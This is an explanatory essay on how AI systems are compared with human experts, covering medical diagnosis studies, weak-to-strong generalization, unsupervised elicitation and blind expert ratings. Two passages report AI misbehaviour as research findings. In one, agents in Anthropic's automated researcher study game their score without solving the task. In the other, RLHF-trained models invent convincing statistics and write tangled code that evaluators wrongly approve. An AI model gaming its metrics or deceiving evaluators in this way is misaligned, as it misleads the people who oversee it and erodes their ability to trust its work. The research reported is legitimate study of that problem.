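The largest reported gap between a diagnostic system and doctors comes from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. A player starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the article supplies the answers, and makes up plausible results for tests the article doesn't mention. Another model marks the diagnosis against the published one. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of these marks and disagreed with only five, mostly because the model's marking was too strict.

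Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act out a discussion among five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis while another objects to wasteful tests. With OpenAI's o3 model, it reached 80% accuracy at an average cost of about $2,400 in tests and visits. Combining several runs raised accuracy to 85.5% and the cost to about $7,200. The 21 doctors who attempted the cases averaged 20% accuracy at a cost of about $3,000, and the best of them reached 41%. The doctors were given only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems did at least as well on those as on the full set.

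The doctors were all generalists and spent about 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues did not let them use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. They say that a search could have turned up the answer, since the original articles are online, and that they wanted to measure what doctors know unaided. They acknowledge that doctors in practice look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists, and they call their human scores a first approximation.

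The first part of the reply is a fair explanation of why the doctors had to work under unusual conditions, but it doesn't show that the conditions made no difference. The management cases that Brodeur and colleagues tested offer some indirect evidence, because doctors who could search the internet still scored far below the model. Reference works alone are unlikely to close a gap of 40 points or more on Microsoft's cases, though specialists might narrow it further.

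Nori and colleagues also ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. MAI-DxO beat the best of 21 generalists working alone without references, but the benchmark cannot show that a system beats a team. Each case has a published answer because doctors eventually worked it out, so a system with a perfect score would only match what those doctors achieved together, though perhaps faster and more cheaply. The cases include no healthy patients, so the benchmark could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

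Early studies of Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, drew a different complaint about fairness. Actors played patients and consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor by text chat, which is natural for a chatbot but not for most doctors. Google has since compared the two in different formats. In the pilot study reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), an automated grader scored text, voice and video consultations with actors.

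| | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, taking the patient's history | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Doctors, taking the patient's history | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, reasoning and diagnosis | 92.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Doctors, reasoning and diagnosis | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |

The complaint is partly right. Doctors scored about 20 points higher on history-taking when they could speak instead of type, which nearly erased AMIE's lead in that skill. AMIE still led in reasoning and diagnosis in every format. The pilot was small, so its margins of error are wide, and a language model may mark answers differently from a doctor. The results are therefore better evidence about the handicap of text chat than about the exact size of AMIE's lead.

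### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) also tested AMIE with real patients. One hundred people chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched for safety problems and never had to stop a conversation. Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to see their clinician. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the patients' records to settle on a final diagnosis for each case. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%.

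A panel of doctors rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the clinicians without knowing their source. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. AMIE therefore equalled the clinicians on diagnosis with real patients but did not surpass them.

Even the tie is hard to interpret. The clinicians could examine patients and order tests, while AMIE had only the conversation. But the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so some of their success may have come from AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because a mild illness had gone away, leaving only a clinician's best guess in the record. The study also had no control group, so it could not show whether patients benefited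 from the chat.

A randomised trial in Kenya did measure benefit to patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics, had built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw 9,691 patients with or without the tool.

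Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool again found better notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group, according to epocrates. But patients did no better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, and the difference was not significant.

The two findings are compatible, though the reviewers' ratings alone would have suggested a clear success. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may affect only a few of them. With failures this rare, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the results are consistent with anything from roughly a fifth fewer failures to more than a third more, and allowing for differences between clinicians widens that range. The comparison was again with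 clinicians working without AI, and the tool only gave advice.

A model that gives good answers can also fail to help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, members of the public who consulted language models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. The study found that neither tests of medical knowledge nor tests with simulated patients had predicted this failure.

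A nationwide trial that Google is running with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, may be a fairer test of AMIE's line of research. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes how the trial will randomly assign real patients to compare AI with standard clinical practice in online appointments. Unlike the Boston study, it will have a control group whose clinicians have not read the AI's suggestions.

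## Does a strong model trained by a weaker one surpass it?

Researchers can check a diagnosis against a biopsy or what later happens to the patient. AI developers also want help with work that people may be unable to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People would still have to judge whether the code was safe and did what the user wanted, and the model would learn from their mistaken judgments as well as their correct ones.

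No such model existed in 2023, so Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, studied an analogy. A small language model took the place of the human teachers, and a large one took the place of the superhuman student. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes, so it is a weak teacher.
2. Train the large model on the small model's labels.
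3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

The researchers had the correct answers all along, so they could score all three models. If the student outperforms its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The measure is relative, so a teacher at 79%, a student at 79.6% and a ceiling of 80% also give 0.6.

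### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by a factor of about ten million in the computing power spent on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The 22 language tasks consisted of yes/no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to turn human ratings into a training signal for chatbots.

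| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on the teacher's labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Teaching in stages, through models of intermediate size |
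| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the chatbot answers |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of model sizes. But they recovered the smallest share of the performance gap on reward modelling, the task of the three that is closest to how developers use human judgments. No remedy worked on every task. Teaching in stages made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Training on the text of the answers raised the share of the gap recovered on reward modelling by 10 to 20 percentage points.

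Burns and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the usual one penalises the student for departing from the teacher's label. The extra term rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if that answer differs from the teacher's label. If the student is fairly sure that the answer is yes and the teacher's label is no, the usual loss pulls the student towards no and the extra term pulls it back towards yes. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, as one would expect, since reinforcing the student's answers helps only if they are better than the teacher's.

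### Knowing more than the teacher before the lesson starts

A student can surpass its teacher without learning anything from it, and PGR counts that performance in full. The large models in these experiments had already learned a great deal before being trained on any weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that on seven of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples often worked about as well as training them on correct labels.

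Results in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show how much the student's ability before training can affect PGR. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, a teacher with one billion parameters got 43.1% right. A student from the same family with 13 billion parameters got 73.8% right before any further training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Training on the teacher's labels gave the student a PGR of 0.83, but it would have scored 0.81 without that training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student instead of from the teacher. Measured this way, the teacher's labels produced only 12% of the gain that correct labels did.

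In another family of models, the teacher did help. It got 52.6% of the questions right, and its labels raised a 14-billion-parameter student from 79.4% to 86.0%, compared with the 87.0% it would have reached with correct labels. So a teacher can improve a student that is already much better than itself. Burns and colleagues explain this kind of result by saying that the weak labels only have to show the student which of its existing abilities the task calls for, rather than teach it a new one.

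One of their experiments supports this explanation. They froze the large model and trained a linear classifier on its internal activity, using correct labels, to see how easily the right answers could be read off. The classifier was right 72% of the time. When they repeated the test after training the large model on the weak teacher's labels, the classifier was right 78% of the time, so training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activity.

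### Why a student may not copy its teacher's errors

A student with unlimited data and capacity, trained only to match its teacher, would copy the teacher exactly and have a PGR of zero. Real students copy their teachers much less closely. Burns and colleagues found that students repeated some of their teachers' mistakes, but larger students repeated fewer, even though they had more capacity to learn them. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The student seemed to learn the task faster than it learned the teacher's mistakes.

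Charikar and colleagues (2024) found a formula for the gain in a simplified setting, which Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate. Write *f* for the correct answer, *g* for the teacher's answer and *s* for the student's, all of them numbers. Suppose the student can express only certain patterns, gets as close to the teacher as those patterns allow, and could express the truth if it were taught it. Then

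E[(*g* − *f*)²] − E[(*s* − *f*)²] = E[(*g* − *s*)²].

The left side is the reduction in mean squared error from teacher to student, and the right side is how far the student disagrees with the teacher. If the teacher's error is 25 and the disagreement is 16, the student's error is 9. The formula is Pythagoras's theorem. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that lies in directions the student can express, but not the part at right angles to those directions.

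The formula seems to offer what evaluators lack, because measuring the disagreement between student and teacher requires no correct answers. But it assumes that the truth is something the student can express. Li and Cai show what happens without that assumption, for the same kind of student:

gain = E[(*g* − *s*)²] − 2E[*f*(*g* − *s*)]

The new term measures whether the part of the teacher's answers that the student dropped was related to the truth. If it was, the student has lost useful information. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the questions, the teachers' answers and the students are identical. In the first, the dropped pattern was correct, and the student's error is 4.25 against the teacher's 3.25. In the second, the pattern was wrong, and the student's error is 8.25 against the teacher's 11.25. Someone who saw only the teacher's and student's answers could not tell whether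 the student was better or worse than the teacher, however many unlabelled questions they had. But the new term is a single average, so a limited number of correct answers can be enough to estimate it.

A more accurate teacher is therefore not always a better one. In another example by Li and Cai, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can express the teachers' largest mistakes.

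### Stopping before the errors arrive

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) used random-feature models to attribute the gain to the timing of training. These are simple neural networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the weights that combine its outputs. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) extends this work. The teacher is a narrow network that has learned the truth as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide and learns only from the teacher's answers.

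The teacher's answers can be written as a sum of simple and complicated patterns. After training for time *t*, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψ*t*) of each pattern, where ψ is larger for simpler patterns. At *t* = 5, it has learned 99% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 5% of a pattern with ψ = 0.01. If the truth is simple and the teacher's errors are spread over many complicated patterns, a student that stops training at this point has learned most of the truth and few of the errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher.

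On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can be no smaller than the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette show that students can come close to this limit when the truth is a single pattern of a certain kind. When the truth combines simple and complicated patterns, the best time to stop training may differ between them, and the improvement can be smaller. Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the best stopping time also depends on the complexity of the truth and the size of the teacher's error, which a real trainer would not know.

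### Good teachers and equal students

If students improve by removing their teachers' noise, they have less to gain from a teacher with little noise. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, for random-feature models whose training penalises large weights. A scaling law describes how quickly error shrinks as the amount of data, *n*, grows. With a hundred times as much data, error falls tenfold if it is proportional to 1/√*n* and a hundredfold if it is proportional to 1/*n*.

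Wu and colleagues prove that if the teacher's penalty and size were already the best possible, no student can have a better scaling law: its errors may be smaller by a constant factor, but they can't shrink faster. If the teacher was badly tuned and most of its error comes from noise, a suitable student can always have a better scaling law. In some cases the student's errors shrink as fast as any method could make them, even though the teacher's never approach zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a similar conclusion for models trained one example at a time, where the student filters out noise left by the teacher's own training. Some weak-to-strong gains therefore come from correcting the errors of a poorly trained teacher. Human labels are noisy too, so a student can probably correct some of their errors, but a belief that all the labellers share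 is not this kind of noise.

A student can surpass its teacher without being a stronger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are the same type of linear model, trained by the same rule until neither can fit its data any better. The student is trained without early stopping or a penalty on large weights, yet it still beats the teacher if it sees an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few labels, it learns too little of the truth, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise, so a moderate amount of data serves the same purpose as early stopping.

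Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw the same rise and fall in real language models, where adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage. Collecting more human labels could therefore make a student more like its teachers without making it more accurate.

### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to filter out the wrong labels, since they cause the harm. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes answering. They train this "trust function" on questions with known answers, then apply it to a different set of questions whose answers they withhold. They give the student only the labels with the highest trust scores.

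For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on one multiple-choice test and then rated answers on five others. The smaller teacher, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right only about half the time, but 98% of the selected labels were correct. Compared with a student trained on correct labels, the student did as well in five of eight teacher-student pairings, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. The 13-billion-parameter student that had gained less than a point from unfiltered labels reached 80.9% with the selected labels and 81.2% with correct ones.

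The benefit was smaller in mathematics. A teacher that solved about 4% of the test problems trained a student that could already solve 18.9%. Unfiltered labels raised the student to 26.0%, trusted labels to 26.6% and correct labels to 27.4%.

The method reduces the need for correct answers but doesn't remove it, because the trust function has to learn from similar questions with known answers. The function became less reliable when the question format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. With human teachers, developers could train a trust function on questions that experts can settle and use it on harder ones. That might catch careless errors and guesses. But the training questions would contain no examples of mistakes that the experts don't recognise, and those may be the mistakes that matter on the hardest questions.

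### From small models to human teachers

All these experiments depend on correct labels, which the trainers of a superhuman system would not have. Calculating PGR requires the true accuracy of the teacher, the student and the ceiling, and the ceiling must also be trained on correct labels. Without them, trainers could see only how often the student and its teachers disagree, not who is right. Burns and colleagues accept this, and propose the analogy as a way to develop methods while the answers are known, in the hope that methods that work there will also work on questions nobody can mark. The experiments can therefore support a method, but they cannot certify that a particular student has surpassed its human teachers, and how strongly they support the method depends on how well the analogy holds.

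The "correct" labels are often human judgments themselves, as in reward modelling, where the task is to predict people's preferences, and in language tasks about ethics or sentiment. A student that recovered the whole gap on such a task would have matched the human labels, not surpassed them. The chess puzzles are an exception, because the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Another weakness is that the student's pretraining text may have included the answers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4 was pretrained on simple science questions similar to those in one of their tests. More generally, the student was pretrained on a vast amount of writing by people better at these tasks than its teacher. A future model will have no examples of superhuman answers in its pretraining text, so its superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

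Burns and colleagues trained a newer vision model on the classifications of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The newer model had previously learned only from unlabeled images, yet it became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model never saw expressed as answers, although image classification is still a task that people do well.

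*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) presents a theory in which the method works because of the strong model's prior knowledge. Pretraining has already narrowed down where the relevant feature lies, and the weak teacher's labels then identify it. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the size of the narrowed region instead of the whole space of possible inputs. That pretraining has achieved this narrowing is an assumption of the theory. For human teachers, the question is then whether a superhuman model has already organised its knowledge so that our labels can pick out the relevant part.

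The main theoretical worry for Burns and colleagues is that a strong model may copy human errors more readily than a small model's errors. A language model's training data contains a great deal about what people believe but very little about how a small, half-trained model goes wrong, so the small model's errors may be harder to copy. Suppose human labels are right 80% of the time and wrong in a predictable way on the rest. Giving the true answer matches 80% of the labels, while giving the answer a person would give matches all of them, so training favours the second. Larger students copied small models' errors less than smaller students did, but they may copy human errors more because they are better at predicting people.

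Burns and colleagues agree that this may make their results too optimistic. In their early experiments with artificial teachers, students improved less when the teacher's errors were easier to imitate, but the confidence loss could still help. They also suggest checking this more directly by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model on questions that adults can mark.

### Tuning against the truth

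Correct answers can also influence the student even if it never trains on them. Burns and colleagues report that they repeatedly checked their methods against the correct answers during development. On the language tasks, using the correct answers instead of the teacher's labels to decide when to stop training recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap. Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end of the project. This protects against methods that suit only particular tasks or models, but the researchers still developed the general approach by trial and error, checking it against the correct answers.

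Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took such tuning much further at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they set nine AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, to raise PGR on a task of predicting preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR score each time. The researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

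Even if nobody cheats, picking the best of many scores exaggerates success, as it does in offline reinforcement learning, so the winning method should be tested on something new. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

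The agents' discovery was real, since the best method also worked on two tasks it was not built for. But they found that method by repeatedly checking against the ground truth, and the failure on a larger model suggests that a method chosen this way can't be assumed to work where the ground truth is unavailable.

### Training without a teacher

If human labels hold a strong model back, developers could try leaving them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label the training examples itself and then learn from its own labels. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

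score = α Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

Here *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its proposed label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can easily predict each label from the others. If "3 + 4 = 7" is labelled true and "5 + 5 = 8" is labelled false, the model will readily predict that "5 + 5 = 10" is true. If the first two are both labelled true, it can't infer what the labels mean. The second part penalises sets with contradictory labels, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time.

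Models trained this way answered school mathematics questions and questions about common misconceptions as well as models trained on correct labels did. They were better than models trained on human labels at judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. The answer key for that task was the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that the method can predict a human vote better than training on noisy individual labels can, but not that it judges better than people do.

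The clearest evidence of surpassing people comes from a task whose correct answers did not depend on annotators' judgment. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man had written. The bloggers' self-reported gender provided the correct answers. The model got 80% right, the same as when it learned from correct labels. Five annotators, all native English speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, got 60% on a sample of 100 pairs. Sampling error could shift the human score by about 10 points either way, which is not enough to close the gap.

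The researchers also tried the annotators as teachers. Their labels on 48 training pairs were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance, and showing the model these labels failed to bring out its full ability. This is a small test of weak human teaching on a task where the model was superhuman, and the model did better without the teachers. It is weaker evidence about expert teachers, since the annotators were freelancers, not specialists in identifying authors. The model's knowledge also came from people in another sense, because its pretraining text probably included many writers who mentioned their gender. Like Brahe's journal, that text recorded facts that its readers had never worked out how to use.

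Wen and colleagues then applied the method to a working chatbot. A reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the preference labels that Anthropic had collected for its own products. They used each reward model to train a chatbot, and the chatbot trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons between the two. Another Anthropic reward model judged the comparisons, so the win rate reflects that model's scores. Both chatbots were far behind the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained for much longer.

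The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because it does not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. The researchers intended that failure, but a model could also settle on the wrong concept when they want the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more prominent to the model than truth and that people cannot detect. It cites an earlier demonstration in which a related method sorted statements by such a feature instead of by whether they were true. Labels based on the wrong feature can be just as easy to predict from one another as correct ones, so a high score would not reveal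 the error.

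## If experts prefer the system's work, is it better?

When nobody can supply correct answers, evaluators can still show people two pieces of work, without saying which one the system made, and ask which is better. This seems to get past the limits of human labels, because recognising good work, such as a funny joke, is often easier than producing it.

Cunningham attributes the gap to tacit knowledge, which people use when they make judgments but cannot consciously consult. Similarly, people are much better at recognising a word they have seen before than at recalling it. Someone writing an article tries a few drafts, guided by conscious ideas about what makes an article good. A system that has learned to predict readers' ratings can try thousands of drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. It could surpass everyone who wrote the examples while using only knowledge that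 the raters already had. This works only if better work gets higher ratings, even when it is unlike anything the raters have seen.

### Summaries and the people who wrote them

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave an early demonstration at OpenAI. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a post on Reddit, a discussion site. They then trained a reward model to give each summary a score *r*, so that

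P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. Reinforcement learning then trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly, with a penalty for writing too differently from how it originally did.

The people who wrote the posts also wrote the human summaries. When a model learned only to imitate these summaries, raters preferred its summaries to the human ones 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of the size that also learned from ratings, the figure was 61%. For the largest model trained on ratings, it was about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries.

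Cunningham doubts that the comparison was fair, because the raters had explicit criteria and the human writers apparently did not. The raters judged how well a summary would inform someone who could not see the post, while the writers were adding a short note for readers who could see the full post.

In a test on news articles, the same raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the highlights that the news site had published with it. By this measure, a program that copies those three sentences is better at summarising than the people who wrote the highlights. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the preference was strong and found that in 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline.

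For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarise news articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, and had a version of GPT-3 write summaries of the same length. Raters who did not know the source liked the two equally. The raters hardly agreed with each other about which summaries were better, although each had fairly consistent preferences. Other writers and models may give a different result. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a finding that people preferred language models' summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time.

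One of the raters also wrote summaries for the project. This rater paraphrased heavily when writing, yet preferred the model's summaries, which copied much more, 57% of the time. That fits the idea that people rate differently from how they write, but with 100 pairs the result could easily be chance.

### Research ideas before anyone tries them

A research idea is harder to check than a summary, because its value depends largely on experiments that nobody has run. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. For each of seven topics, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, generated 4,000 ideas, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 left. The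 team took 49 of the highest-ranked ideas. A language model then rewrote every idea, human or generated, in the same style so that the prose would not reveal its source.

Seventy-nine expert reviewers scored the ideas blind on a scale from 1 to 10. For novelty, the system's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human experts' ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in three statistical tests. The overall scores were 4.85 for the system and 4.68 for the humans, too close to establish a difference. The study therefore found that reviewers considered the system's ideas more novel, but not that they considered them better overall.

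The human ideas were also not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The system's entries were selected as the best from a large pool of its own ideas.

The reviewers' scores were not very reliable either. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference reached 66% on the same measure. Overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting an idea seemed (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible it seemed (0.10).

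Even the novelty scores depend on what reviewers look for. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts found that 12 of the 50 copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit, which the original authors confirmed. Two of the 12 were among the four examples that Si and colleagues had published. This shows that an expert can miss copying when asked only to rate novelty. It does not show that the system copied more than people do, because Gupta and Pruthi did not put human ideas through the same search.

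### The same ideas after the experiments

Si and colleagues had planned from the start to test the ideas in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to researchers who carried them out without knowing whether a person or the system had thought of them. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with the system's. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

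| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | System's ideas, before | System's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The system's ideas led on all four measures before the experiments and trailed on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The reversal is less certain, because none of the differences in the final scores is statistically significant when each project is counted once. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the human lead significant on most measures, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The safest reading is that the system's advantage disappeared and that the human ideas may have been better.

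Poor execution does not seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and on how closely they followed the original idea. The researchers made about three changes per idea in each group, all to experimental details. In six of the system's projects, they replaced an expensive human-rater study with an automatic evaluation, which weakened the result, but excluding those projects did not change the findings. Researchers working on human ideas did spend longer, 113 hours compared with 94 for those working on the system's ideas.

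The reviewers' comments offer a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, they could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative or needed too much computing power. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related, and among the system's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

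The second round still relied on expert opinion, but the experts could see results. It covered only prompting research and a model that newer ones have long since replaced, so it is weak evidence about the ideas of current systems. It also showed that reviewers have difficulty judging untested ideas, a problem that a better model would not fix.

### Experts against outcomes

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used benchmark results rather than opinion to determine the right answers. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had scored higher on most of the benchmarks where both were tested. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Choosing the best expert for each topic after seeing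 the results raised this to 27. When the more mathematically complex method had done worse, its complexity often misled the experts.

The experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had voted by tossing coins. The chance rate is above 50% because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, got 29 of the 45 right. Its seven-pair lead over the experts' vote could partly be luck, but it also got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance. The system's accuracy therefore came from training on measured results, and training it on experts' preferences would have taught it judgments hardly better than guesses. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success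 Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled 11,488 such pairs to train smaller models.

### What training on approval can do

Preference is even less reliable when a system trains on it, because the system may learn to win approval in ways unrelated to quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test.

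| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests, to imitate evaluators | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. If a system is right with probability *a*, and evaluators approve a share *t* of its right answers and *f* of its wrong ones, then

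approval = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Approval can therefore rise because the system is right more often or because its mistakes are harder to spot, and the approval rate alone does not show which. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

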